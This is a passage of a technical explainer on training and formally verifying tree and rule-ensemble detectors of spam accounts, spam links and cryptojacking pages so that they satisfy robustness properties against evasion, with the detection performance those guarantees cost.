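Monotonicity is most useful against attackers who hide malicious content by adding harmless content. If a malware detector's score can only rise as a program gets larger or does more, padding the program cannot lower its score. When a spam detector is monotonic in follower count, a spammer can lower the score through that feature only by acquiring more followers, which costs money.

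For links, however, monotonicity guarantees only that posting a larger share of them never lowers the score. A spammer trying to evade the detector will post a smaller share, and the score may then fall. Monotonicity has a similar weakness for user names, because shortening a name from fifteen characters to five is free and may lower the score. Only names of four characters or fewer are expensive.

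The property for followers also has a gap, because the detector uses the ratio of accounts followed to followers as a separate feature. An account that follows 400 people and goes from 100 to 200 followers changes its ratio from 4 to 2. The monotonicity property compares only inputs with the same ratio, so it does not apply to this change, and the score may rise or fall. A spammer might even lower the score by losing followers, and the detector would still satisfy the property.

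### Stability

Stability limits how much the score can depend on one feature. For a feature j and a constant c, it requires that

for all x, x′: xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j ⇒ |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

The feature may change by any amount, so the property suits features that a spammer can set freely. Chen and colleagues require it for all eight low-cost features and set c = 8.

They also give a version for several features, in which the score may change by at most c times the number of features that changed. This makes c a Lipschitz constant for a distance that counts changed features and ignores the size of each change. Rule ensembles usually have no finite Lipschitz constant for ordinary distances, but they have one for this distance because even the smallest change to a feature counts as 1.

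To see how much protection a constant of 8 gives, we can convert scores into probabilities. The earlier two-class confidence formula, without the absolute value, gives the probability that an account with score s is malicious:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A probability of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, or a score of ln 49, about 3.89. An account with a score of 7.9 has a probability of 99.96%. Under stability, changing one low-cost feature can still lower that account's score by 8, to −0.1, and the detector then labels it benign. Stability alone guarantees the malicious label only for accounts that score at least 8.

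A smaller constant extends the guarantee to more accounts. Chen and colleagues also trained detectors with constants of 4 and 2. After a change to one low-cost feature, these detectors still flag any account they had given a spam probability of at least 98.2% and 88.1%, respectively. A detector with a small constant can make less use of low-cost features, so it may catch less spam.

### High confidence

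The high-confidence property protects the label directly. For a set J of low-cost features and a probability threshold δ, it requires that

for all x, x′: xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i outside J, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ ⇒ F(x′) ≥ 0.

If the detector is at least δ sure that an account is malicious, no change to the features in J can make it label the account benign. Chen and colleagues set δ to 98%. An account with a score of 7.9 must therefore keep its malicious label, although stability with a constant of 8 would allow the label to change to benign.

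This property is similar to the asymmetric confidence property for neural networks, but it protects only malicious labels, which are the ones a spammer wants to change. It allows changes of any size to the chosen features. Below the threshold, low-cost features can still determine the label, so the detector can use them to classify doubtful accounts.

The definition allows all features in J to change together, but Chen and colleagues apply it to one low-cost feature at a time. In their detector, for example, J contains only the link share or only the number of tweets. If J contained all eight low-cost features, the property would protect high-confidence accounts against every combination of changes to them, which is a much stronger requirement.

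A related property, maximum score decrease, limits how far the score can fall:

for all x, x′: xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i outside J ⇒ F(x) − F(x′) ≤ g⁻¹(δ),

where g⁻¹(δ) is the score that corresponds to the threshold, here 3.89. It implies the high-confidence property. If an account's probability is at least 98%, its score is at least 3.89. A fall of at most 3.89 leaves the score at zero or above, so the label stays malicious.

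A classifier can satisfy the high-confidence property without satisfying the stronger property, which limits how far the score can fall. Suppose changing a feature lowers an account's score from 10 to 2. The account is still labeled malicious, as the high-confidence property requires, but the drop of 8 exceeds the stronger property's limit. Chen and colleagues use this limit to speed up training, but their verifier checks the high-confidence property itself.

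Stability with a constant of 3.89 or less would also imply high confidence for single features. The detector's constant of 8 is too large for this, so it needs high confidence as a separate property.

### Redundancy

A spammer who changes one low-cost feature will often change a related one too. Posting more tweets raises the total and the daily average, for example. Redundancy handles such changes by putting low-cost features into groups J₁, …, J_M. It requires that

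for all x, x′: x and x′ differ only in features from these groups, at least one group has not changed, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ ⇒ F(x′) ≥ 0.

A spammer who changes only low-cost features therefore has to change at least one in every group to evade a high-confidence detection. Any one group, together with the high-cost features, must contain enough information to keep the label malicious.

Chen and colleagues apply this to every pair of their four groups, again with a threshold of 98%. With two groups, "at least one group has not changed" means that all changes are within the other group. They therefore require that a spammer cannot evade a high-confidence detection by changing features in only one group. For example, if the spammer sets both link features to zero, or changes both the user name and the profile description, the label must still be malicious.

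Applying the definition to pairs of groups means that changing features in two groups can be enough for a spammer to evade detection. Applying it once to all four groups would have required the spammer to change features in every group.

Redundancy implies the high-confidence property as they specify it, because every low-cost feature belongs to one of the groups. High confidence does not imply redundancy, because it doesn't cover changes to both features in a group.

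### Small neighbourhood

The remaining property returns to distance, but adjusts for the different units. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation σᵢ, a measure of how widely its values vary:

d(x, x′) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / σᵢ.

For chosen constants ε and c, it requires that

for all x, x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ cε.

This property is the (ε, δ) definition used for neural networks, except that the features are rescaled and the output may change by at most cε. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and c to 50. If all 15 features change at once, each by up to 10% of its standard deviation, the score may therefore change by at most 5. An account with a score of at least 5, which means a predicted probability of at least 99.3% that it is malicious, keeps its malicious label after any such change.

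The property is the only one of the five that limits the effect of changing high-cost and low-cost features together, but it weakens quickly as the changes grow. A change of 20% of a standard deviation counts as two steps of 10%, so the score can move by up to 10. For a full standard deviation, it can move by up to 50.

A small change on this scale can be large in practice. A few accounts with millions of followers can make the standard deviation very large. If it were 50,000, a change of 0.1 standard deviations could add 5,000 followers to an account that started with 100.

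### Changing two low-cost features together

The guarantees differ most clearly when a spammer changes two features at once. Stability still gives a bound, because we can treat the changes one at a time. Each moves the score by at most 8, so together they move it by at most 16. Similarly, one change can lower the score by at most 3.89, so two can lower it by at most 7.78.

The high-confidence property can hold for each feature separately and still fail when a spammer changes two features together. For example, changing the profile description might lower an account's score from 6 to 1. The detector still labels the account malicious, so the property holds for that change. But the detector's confidence is now below the 98% threshold, so the property doesn't cover further changes. Changing the link share as well could then lower the score to −2, and the account would evade the detector.

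The following table gives the lowest score at which each property, on its own, guarantees that an account stays classified as malicious. The low-cost features may change by any amount, while the other features stay the same.

| Property | One feature changes | Two in the same group | Two in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, c = 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| High confidence for single features, δ = 98% | 3.89 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
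| Maximum score decrease for single features | 3.89 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| Redundancy for pairs of groups, δ = 98% | 3.89 | 3.89 | No guarantee |

The table omits small neighbourhood because that property gives no fixed bound that holds regardless of the size of the change. If the changes are within its limits, an account with a score of at least 5 is still classified as malicious, however many features change. Monotonicity guarantees that the score cannot fall if both features move in the more suspicious direction, whatever the starting score. If one of them moves the other way, monotonicity gives no guarantee about the combined change.

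A detector that satisfies several properties can do better than the table suggests. Take an account with a score of at least

8 + 3.89 = 11.89.

If an account starts with a score of at least 11.89, stability keeps the score at 3.89 or above after a change to one low-cost feature. The high-confidence property still applies at that score, so changing a second feature cannot get the account classified as benign. Together, the two properties lower the required starting score from 16 to 11.89 for features in different groups. A score of 11.89 is still a probability of about 99.9993%, so the guarantee is useful only if the detector gives many spam accounts such high scores.

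Padding a timeline with harmless tweets usually changes more than two features. The 600 tweets in the earlier example raise the total and the daily average, lower both link shares and probably alter the two mention shares. Because these changes affect three groups, neither high confidence nor redundancy, as Chen and colleagues specify them, covers the attack. Stability limits the effect of six features to 48 points, but only if all the high-cost features stay the same. The new tweets would probably change one of those, the similarity between the account's tweets, in which case the stability bound does not apply either. A defender could cover padding by putting all seven tweet features in one set J and requiring high confidence when they change together.

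## How is a classifier trained until its properties are proved?

Ordinary training only reduces a classifier's errors on labelled examples, so the classifier may still violate a property such as monotonicity or stability for some inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore alternate training with verification. A verifier searches all pairs of inputs for a violation, and a training program then adjusts the classifier to remove it. These steps repeat until the verifier proves that no violations remain. The method requires a classifier that a solver can analyse exactly.

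### Logic ensembles

Chen and colleagues call this classifier a logic ensemble. It consists of clauses of the form

B₁ ∧ B₂ ∧ … ∧ Bₘ → R.

Each B is a threshold test on one feature, written ηxⱼ < β, and R is a number. If an input passes every test in the clause, the clause adds R to the score, and otherwise it adds nothing. Training can change η, β and R. A negative η reverses the direction of a test, so −x < −0.5 means x > 0.5.

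The three-rule spam detector from earlier is a logic ensemble with four clauses. Three of the clauses, such as "age < 90 → 1.2", have one test each, and the fourth always adds −2.0.

Logic ensembles generalise decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds a value. To turn the tree into a logic ensemble, we write one clause for each leaf, containing the tests on the path to it. Exactly one leaf of a tree applies to each input, but several clauses of a logic ensemble can apply at once. A single tree would need eight leaves to represent the three-rule detector, one for each combination of outcomes. Several small trees could represent it together, but Chen and colleagues note that, for a given number of clauses, logic ensembles can represent structures that tree ensembles cannot.

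In both kinds of model, the thresholds cut the input space into boxes, and the score is constant within each box. A verifier therefore has finitely many cases to check, but the number can be huge. With 15 features and ten thresholds on each, there are 11¹⁵ boxes, or about four quadrillion, and a two-safety property concerns pairs of boxes. The verifier needs a way to search these pairs without listing them all.

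### Writing the property as an integer program

Chen and colleagues' verifier builds an integer linear program, which is a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. The program's solutions are the violations of the property, and the verifier passes the program to a solver.

They illustrate this with a detector of cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The detector has two features. One records whether the page uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers, and the other is the number of web workers, which are background threads. More workers should never make a page look less suspicious, so the score must be monotonically increasing in their number. The detector starts with three clauses:

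- no WebAssembly and fewer than 1.5 workers → −1.99
- WebAssembly and fewer than 1.5 workers → 1.39
- at least 1.5 and fewer than 3.5 workers → 1.25

Let p₁ be 1 if the page does not use WebAssembly, p₂ be 1 if it has fewer than 1.5 workers, and p₃ be 1 if it has fewer than 3.5. Each clause also gets a variable that is 1 when the clause applies, so the score is

F(x) = −1.99·l₀ + 1.39·l₁ + 1.25·l₂.

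Linear inequalities tie the clause variables to the tests. The second clause applies when p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, which we can write as

l₁ ≤ 1 − p₁, l₁ ≤ p₂, l₁ ≥ p₂ − p₁.

The verifier also has to rule out impossible pages. A page with fewer than 1.5 workers must have fewer than 3.5, so the verifier adds the constraint p₂ ≤ p₃. Without it, the solver could return a page that has both one worker and at least four. For whole-number features, the verifier merges tests that always agree, such as x < 0.2 and x < 0.3.

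Every variable then gets a second copy, marked with a prime, for the changed input x′. Only the number of workers may differ, so p₁ = p₁′. Because x′ has more workers, it passes fewer of the "fewer than" tests. The last constraint, F(x) > F(x′), negates what the property requires.

The program has a solution with p = (0, 1, 1) and p′ = (0, 0, 1). The first input is a page with WebAssembly and one worker, which scores 1.39. The second is the same page with three workers, which scores 1.25. This pair is a counterexample to the property. If the program had no solution, no pair of boxes would contain a violation. Every input lies in some box, so this would prove the property for all pairs of inputs.

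For other properties, the verifier changes the constraints on the two scores and on which features may differ. A pair violates stability if its scores differ by more than c. For a threshold of 98%, a pair violates high confidence if F(x) is at least 3.89 and F(x′) is below zero. Redundancy uses the same two conditions on the scores but allows all the features in one group to change.

Small neighbourhood is harder to verify because it depends on distances, and the test variables only record which box an input is in. For each threshold β, the verifier adds tests at β − εσ and β + εσ, where σ is the feature's standard deviation. A change of at most εσ can cross the threshold only if the feature starts between those two values.

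### Removing a counterexample

Chen and colleagues build the ensemble by boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each chosen to reduce the errors that remain. After each addition, they repair the whole ensemble before adding the next tree. The repair follows counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method from program synthesis in which a verifier's counterexamples steer the search for a correct program:

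1. The verifier checks every property and returns a counterexample for each one that fails.
2. The training program turns each counterexample into a constraint on the clause values R and adds it to a list, which it keeps for the rest of training.
3. It retrains the classifier for one pass over the data, subject to every constraint on the list.
4. The verifier checks the new classifier, and the steps repeat if any property still fails.

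In the cryptojacking example, the clause values for one worker and three workers are R₁ = 1.39 and R₂ = 1.25, so the constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂. This constraint removes more than one counterexample, because all pages to which the same clauses apply have the same score. Among pages with WebAssembly, it covers every comparison between a page with at most one worker and a page with two or three.

Simply overwriting the clause values could ruin the detector's accuracy, so the training program searches for values that also fit the data. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work directly on threshold tests, because moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change any scores. Chen and colleagues therefore smooth the classifier with Continuous Logic Networks, a technique that replaces each test with an S-shaped curve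 from 0 to 1 and each "and" with multiplication.

Suppose the curve for "fewer than 1.5 workers" is 1 / (1 + e^(−4(1.5 − workers))). A page with one worker gets 0.88 and a page with three gets 0.002. If the WebAssembly test also gives 0.88, the second clause applies to the one-worker page to degree 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.78. The clause adds 0.78 × 1.39 ≈ 1.08 to the smoothed score, and small changes to its thresholds now change that amount.

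After each step of gradient descent, the program moves the clause values to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints, which is called projection. The nearest point to (1.39, 1.25) with R₁ ≤ R₂ is (1.32, 1.32), the values Chen and colleagues give for the retrained detector. The program then turns the smooth curves back into threshold tests, and the verifier runs again. In their account, the detector now passes and the process stops.

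However, none of the three clauses in the printed example applies to a page with four or more workers, so such a page scores 0, less than the 1.32 of a page with three. If pages can have that many workers, the verifier would find another counterexample. The example probably leaves out a clause for simplicity, since a decision tree has a leaf for every input.

### Which properties the method supports

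The method can handle any property of the form

for all x₁, …, xₖ: μ(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ ν(F(x₁), …, F(xₖ)),

provided that the scores permitted by ν form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The condition μ on the inputs does not have to be convex, though the verifier must be able to encode it.

While the tests stay fixed, every score is a sum of clause values, so a convex condition on the scores is also a convex condition on the clause values. Several such conditions together are still convex, so the program can do the projection by finding the nearest point that satisfies all of them.

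Monotonicity and stability place convex conditions on the scores of x and x′, but requiring x and x′ to have the same label is not a convex condition. The score pairs (3, 1) and (−1, −3) both meet this requirement, but their midpoint, (1, −1), gives different labels. An engineer who wants equal labels has to train for a stronger condition that is convex.

The high-confidence property is not convex, because it permits the score pairs (3, −5) and (10, 0) but not their midpoint, (6.5, −2.5). For training, Chen and colleagues instead use the maximum score decrease, which is convex.

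### What the final check adds

The constraints do not prove that the classifier has the property. Each constraint removes a counterexample only while the tests keep their current thresholds, and retraining can also change those thresholds or even reverse a test. Chen and colleagues mention x < 5 becoming −0.5x < 2, which means x > −4.

If retraining lowered the 1.5 in the third cryptojacking clause to 0.9 and left the other thresholds unchanged, two clauses would apply to a page with WebAssembly and one worker. That page would score 1.32 + 1.32 = 2.64, while the page with three workers would still score 1.32. The constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ would still hold, but the detector would violate monotonicity again.

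The guarantee therefore comes from the last run of the verifier, on the exact classifier that the defender will use. Unlike mistakes in the verifier or the solver, mistakes in smoothing or retraining cannot produce a false proof, though they can reduce accuracy or waste time.

Chen and colleagues state that their algorithm always terminates. Each constraint depends only on which clauses apply to x and which apply to x′. A new counterexample cannot involve the same two sets of clauses as an earlier one for the same property, because the classifier already obeys the constraint from the earlier one, so the loop must eventually run out of combinations. But with 50 clauses there are up to 4⁵⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so this argument gives no useful limit on training time.

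The algorithm may also terminate without a classifier, reporting failure if no clause values satisfy all the constraints. This could happen if one property requires a score of at least 1 for certain accounts and another requires at most −1 for some of the same accounts. The five properties for spam accounts cannot conflict, because setting every clause value to zero satisfies all their constraints, although that detector would label every account malicious. The practical risk with these properties is a detector that provably satisfies them but is inaccurate.

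### Why rules are easier than neural networks

Before 2021, researchers could train classifiers to be monotonic, but their techniques did not extend to other properties. According to Chen and colleagues, the neural network training method DL2 could express several global properties, but it trained on violations near particular examples and achieved only local robustness. They also report that ART, another method for neural networks, would guarantee a property if its measure of remaining violations reached zero, but this never happened in its published experiments.

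Rules are easier to verify than ReLU networks because their scores are constant within each box, so yes-or-no variables can describe everything that affects the score. A ReLU network's output varies within each linear region, so a solver must also track real-valued inputs and neuron outputs.

The advantage in training is probably larger. A neural network multiplies the weights of successive layers, which destroys the convexity that projection needs. For example, suppose a network with a single neuron, v · max(0, wx), must output at most 1 at x = 1. The weights v = 4 and w = 0.25 meet this requirement, and so do v = 0.25 and w = 4, but their average, 2.125 for both weights, gives an output of about 4.5. Correcting the network at one pair of inputs may also leave violations at nearby pairs, whereas a constraint on clause values covers every pair in the same two boxes.

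### How hard the check is for tree ensembles

Later research on verification has concentrated on tree ensembles, which are more common than logic ensembles. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can change the label. They proved that checking this is NP-hard even for a single feature, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof used trees of depth 3, which have at most three tests on the way to a leaf. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extended the result to trees with a single test.

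Varshney and colleagues' proof turns a known hard problem, subset sum, into a sensitivity check. Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. We give each number a yes-or-no feature and a tree that adds the number to the score when its feature is on. One more tree adds −10.5 if a last feature is on and −11.5 if it is off. With only 3 and 8 selected, switching on the last feature moves the score from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes the label. For a target of 12, the last tree would add −11.5 or −12.5, and the last feature could never change the label because no subset adds up to 12. A fast sensitivity check would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

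Stability is easy to check in the same ensemble because the last feature moves the score by exactly 1, whatever the values of the other features. With deeper trees, one feature's effect can depend on the others, so this shortcut no longer works.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real ensembles are manageable. Ahmad and colleagues built a verifier called SensPB, which also uses two copies of the yes-or-no variables but passes its constraints to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. They also tried a solver specialised in arithmetic over such variables, but it performed about the same. They checked one feature at a time, with a limit of one hour per check:

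| Ensemble | Trees | Depth | Features | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 seconds |
| RNA sequences | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 50 | 6 | 784 | 14.9 seconds |
| Randomly generated data | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16.5 seconds |
| IJCNN benchmark | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 seconds |
| Particle physics (Higgs) | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 seconds |

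Some checks on the last two ensembles reached the time limit. The number of trees is a poor guide to difficulty, since 60 trees of depth 8 took about 20 times as long as 200 trees of depth 6. Depth is a likely reason, but the ensembles also differ in their data.

SensPB looks for confident changes of label, which in these tests means that the probability of one class goes from at least 65% to at most 35%. It always rounds the leaf values in the direction that makes a violation easier to find, so if it finds none, the property holds exactly. A counterexample may fall slightly short of the thresholds, but the label still changes. For the ensemble of 200 trees, the rounding error is at most 0.1 in the score, so a reported 65% could really be 63%.

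Varshney and colleagues' verifier, SViM, is about five times as fast on average. It returns to integer programming, with some variables allowed to be fractions, and removes leaves that the changed features cannot affect. If no test on the path to a leaf uses those features, either both inputs reach the leaf or neither does, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores. Many leaves cancel this way, which makes the crucial inequality much shorter.

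SViM finished each of its 1,290 checks on two-class ensembles within an hour on a single processor core. SensPB ran out of time on 205 of them. The largest ensembles had 800 trees with an average depth of 4 or 5, while those with trees of depth 8 had only 60 trees. Checks in which up to five features changed together were no slower, and some were faster, because fewer features had to match in both inputs. This is encouraging for spam detection, where padding a timeline changes several features at once.

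Even local checks can be slow for some models. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size, and that random forests, which average the answers of independently trained trees, took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees. One remedy is to restrict the model, as in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, which describes boosted ensembles whose local robustness can be checked in polynomial time, so the time grows only moderately with size.

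### Realistic and widespread violations

A verifier may return a counterexample that resembles no real input. For an ensemble that recognises handwritten digits, Varshney and colleagues obtained two meaningless blobs, one classified as a 3 and the other as an 8. They then steered the search toward the training data by favouring feature values common in the data and excluding boxes that contain no training examples. Together, these changes lowered the average distance between the counterexamples and the data from 0.57 to 0.17.

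Realistic counterexamples are better evidence that an ensemble has a practical weakness. But excluding empty boxes means the solver can prove only that no violation exists outside them, and a spammer can create an account that falls inside one.

A single counterexample also doesn't show how common violations are. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) describes an analysis that returns a set of boxes containing every input whose label can change with the chosen features. The boxes may also contain some stable inputs, but every input outside them is stable. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the number of sensitive boxes, within a chosen margin of error and with a chosen probability. They tested their tool, XCount, on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. They also confirmed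 that regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, reduced the count.

Such a count could help a defender compare two detectors that both fail a property. But it counts every box equally, even though one box may contain thousands of spam accounts and another none.

Ahmad and colleagues and Varshney and colleagues both leave the training of insensitive tree ensembles to future work. Their verifiers could probably be used in Chen and colleagues' training loop, which needs a pair of inputs whenever a property fails, but the definition of a violation would have to change first. SensPB and SViM require both labels to be confident, so with a threshold of 98% they would look for accounts that go from at least 98% malicious to at most 2%. A fall to 49% already violates the high-confidence property, because the detector then labels the spam account benign.

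## What did the guarantees cost in detecting spam accounts?

The detector for which Chen and colleagues proved all five properties caught 81.6% of the spam accounts in their test set and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the genuine ones. They also trained an ordinary detector on the same data with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted tree ensembles. It caught 87.0% of the spam accounts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the genuine ones. The five guarantees thus lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and barely changed the false-alarm rate.

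### The accounts

The accounts are much older than the detector. For *Seven Months with the Devils* (2011), Lee, Eoff and Caverlee set up 60 honeypots, Twitter accounts that posted random messages and recorded who followed or contacted them. Genuine users have little reason to follow or contact such accounts. Between December 2009 and August 2010, the honeypots attracted about 36,000 accounts, and the researchers kept 22,223 of them as spam accounts after some filtering. For the non-spam class, they drew a random sample of Twitter users and kept the 19,276 that were still active three months later.

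Some of the labels are probably wrong. Twitter suspended only about 23% of the accounts the researchers examined. They sorted these accounts into groups with similar behaviour, inspected the largest groups, and concluded that most of the accounts Twitter had not suspended were also spamming.

Chen and colleagues used 40,000 of the accounts, 36,000 for training and 4,000 for testing, with roughly equal numbers of spam and genuine accounts. They had to rebuild the features and could not recover all of them. Their 15 features do not include the spread of the ID numbers of the accounts that a user follows. Lee and colleagues had found this feature the most informative, because spammers followed people at random.

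Even the ordinary detector of Chen and colleagues did much worse than the original detector, a random forest that caught 98.6% of the spam accounts with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The missing features explain part of the gap. Another part probably comes from the extra weighting Chen and colleagues used in training to reduce false alarms, since a detector that flags fewer genuine accounts usually misses more spam. Their ordinary detector was about 92% accurate overall. Calzavara and colleagues later trained an ordinary tree ensemble on the same 15 features, tuned it to balance missed spam and false alarms, and reached about 95% accuracy.

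The weighting doesn't make the comparison unfair. Both detectors have nearly the same false positive rate, so the difference in true positives is a reasonable measure of how much the guarantees reduced the detection of spam accounts.

### What 5.4 points mean

| Detector | Spam accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Missed per 10,000 spam accounts | Flagged per 10,000 genuine accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
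| Ordinary XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | 1,300 | 230 |
| All five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% | 1,840 | 240 |

For every 10,000 spam accounts, the verified detector misses 540 more than the ordinary one, an increase of 42%.

The test set had only about 2,000 spam accounts, so the 5.4-point drop in the detection rate means about 108 more of them were missed. If we treat the two detection rates as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 8 points. The increase in false positives was about two accounts, which could easily be chance.

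Half of the test accounts are spam, but the share on a real platform is likely to be much lower. If a platform had a million accounts and one in a hundred were spam, the ordinary detector would flag 8,700 spam accounts and 22,770 genuine ones, so about 28% of the flagged accounts would be spam. The guarantees would make little difference, since the figure for the verified detector would be about 26%. With either detector, most of the flagged accounts would belong to genuine users, and the platform would need a further check before suspending anyone.

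The loss may be worth accepting if the guarantees stop enough evasion. Out of 10,000 spam accounts, the ordinary detector catches 8,700 as long as spammers don't react to it. If more than 540 of these 8,700, or 6.2%, learned to evade it and none evaded the verified detector, the verified detector would catch more. Some would evade the verified detector too, because its strongest guarantees cover only accounts with high scores and changes to one or two features. The main experiments did not test the detectors against live spammers, so they don't provide either of the evasion rates a defender would need for this calculation.

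Chen and colleagues also trained detectors with one property each, and they compared the monotonic one with existing classifiers that are monotonic by construction. A defender who needs only monotonicity can use a classifier of that kind, which XGBoost offers as an option, and doesn't need a verifier in the training loop. The verifier is useful for the other four properties and for combining several. Each added property rules out more detectors, so the best fit to the training data can only stay the same or get worse.

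### Neural networks trained with DL2

Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks to satisfy the properties, using DL2. This method turns a property into a penalty that training tries to reduce along with the classification errors. For the requirement that more followers never raise the score, the penalty for a pair of accounts is

max(0, F(x′) − F(x)),

where x′ has more followers than x and is otherwise identical. The pair from earlier, with scores of 0.6 at 120 followers and 0.9 at 500, has a penalty of 0.3. A pair that satisfies the requirement has a penalty of zero.

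During training, DL2 runs an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which the violation grows fastest, to find pairs with a large penalty. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. This resembles the loop that Chen and colleagues use for logic ensembles, but it is weaker in two ways. An attack can miss violations that a verifier would find. The penalty is also only one part of what training minimises, so a small violation may remain if removing it would cause more errors on the labelled accounts.

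Afterwards, attacks found counterexamples for most of the DL2 networks, which proves that those networks lack the property they were trained for. The attacks found none for the remaining networks, which may or may not have the property. A gradient search climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak, so it can miss a violation that occurs only in a small region elsewhere, such as among accounts between 40 and 41 days old with no description.

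This is good evidence that penalising violations is not enough to produce a global guarantee. It is weaker evidence against neural networks in general, because DL2 is only one training method. A verifier for neural networks might also have settled the cases where the attacks failed.

### Spam links

The second dataset contains links posted on Twitter. A spam link often leads through a chain of redirects before it reaches the harmful page. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), the researchers who collected the links wanted features that spammers would need money or effort to change, so most of the 25 features describe these chains. Examples are a chain's length and the number of countries it passes through. The training set has almost 296,000 links. Chen and colleagues treat four features as low-cost, including the number of tweets the account has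 posted.

Leaving out low-cost features stops spammers from exploiting them, but it also makes the detector miss much more spam. Without these features, the score cannot depend on them, which is the strictest form of stability, with a constant of zero. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the detector caught only 79.9% of the spam links, compared with 97.6% for a detector that kept them. Out of 10,000 spam links, it would miss 2,010 instead of 240. Features that spammers can easily change are evidently still very informative about spammers who haven't changed them. Limiting their influence is therefore better than deleting them, provided the limit is loose enough to preserve most of the information.

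*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles*, an earlier project with the same lead author, took another approach to the same links. It rates the cost of raising each feature, and the cost of lowering it, as negligible, low, medium or high. Of the 21 features that don't describe the posting account, 20 have a negligible cost to raise and a higher cost to lower. For instance, a spammer can easily route a link through more countries, but would find it harder to use fewer.

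Monotonicity can account for a feature being cheaper to change in one direction than in the other, which a single list of low-cost features cannot do. If the score never falls when the number of countries rises, spammers cannot lower it by adding countries, which is the cheaper change.

The earlier project used the costs in training. While building each tree, the program assumed that an attacker would move every feature by as much as its cost allowed, and chose tests that still separated spam from benign links. To evaluate the detectors, the researchers simulated an attacker who knows these costs and minimises

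total cost = Σ wⱼ · |change in feature j|,

where the weight wⱼ depends on the feature and on the direction of the change. If training allowed a low-cost feature to move twice as far as a medium-cost one, its weight was half as large. By this measure, the best detector was up to 10.6 times as robust as one with ordinary training.

Such a result is exact for the links that the researchers attacked, because an integer program found the cheapest successful change for each, but it doesn't cover other links. The properties of the 2021 detectors hold for every possible link, but none of them gives the total cost of an evasion.

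The earlier project also found that how much accuracy is lost to robustness depends on the attacker assumed in training. Training against an attacker who can change every feature by the same distance made the link detector significantly worse, while training with realistic attacker costs gave a reasonable balance between accuracy and robustness.

Robust training can even produce a detector that detects very little. On a benchmark in which 90% of the cases were negative, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* reports a robust random forest with 92% accuracy and a false positive rate of only 0.08%, mostly because the model rarely predicted the positive class. Accuracy and the false positive rate are not enough to reveal this problem, so judging a robust detector also requires its true positive rate.

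### Cryptojacking

On the third dataset, which contains web pages that may be mining cryptocurrency, the guarantees increased false alarms. The detector with the combined properties had a false positive rate of 3.2%. If the benign pages in the test set were typical, someone who visits 100 harmless pages a day would see about three false warnings. Most people would probably switch off a browser extension that did this.

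The accounts and the web pages show two forms of the same loss in detection performance. A property that limits how far a feature can move the score makes some spam and some benign items harder to tell apart. The defender can then miss more spam or flag more benign items, and the decision threshold and the weighting determine how much each error increases. So 5.4 points should not be taken as the general loss from enforcing five properties.

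### Training time

Training took much longer when it included the verifier. The times Chen and colleagues report include 29 hours and three days, roughly 1,700 and 4,300 times as long as the time for an ordinary model, which was about a minute.

Three days of computing is not a serious obstacle for a platform that retrains its detector every few months, but it matters more when spammers change tactics quickly. A platform that retrains every night could not keep that schedule, and it could not make small changes to the verified detector between runs, because even a small update needs a new proof. It could use an older detector with guarantees, a newer one without them, or both. If it runs both and flags an account when either detector does, it gets the false alarms of both.

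### Checking the properties account by account

Calzavara and colleagues later used the same accounts and links to test their easily verified tree ensembles. They call the ensembles "large-spread" because the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature must be far apart. An attacker's change to a feature can then affect at most one tree, so a verifier can analyse the trees one by one and combine the results.

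They trained a separate ensemble for each of three properties, using the constants that Chen and colleagues had chosen. They checked the properties only locally, for changes to the test items, and every item passed. The table compares each ensemble with the best ordinary one. F1 is a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses spam or raises false alarms.

| Data | Property | Accuracy | Accuracy lost | F1 lost | Time to check the test set |
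|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Stability | 95% | 0 points | 1 point | 3 seconds |
| Accounts | Maximum score decrease | 94% | 1 point | 2 points | 1 second |
| Accounts | Small neighbourhood | 93% | 2 points | 3 points | 1 second |
| Links | Stability | 97% | 2 points | 2 points | 12 seconds |
| Links | Maximum score decrease | 99% | 0 points | 1 point | 8 seconds |
| Links | Small neighbourhood | 99% | 0 points | 1 point | 4 seconds |

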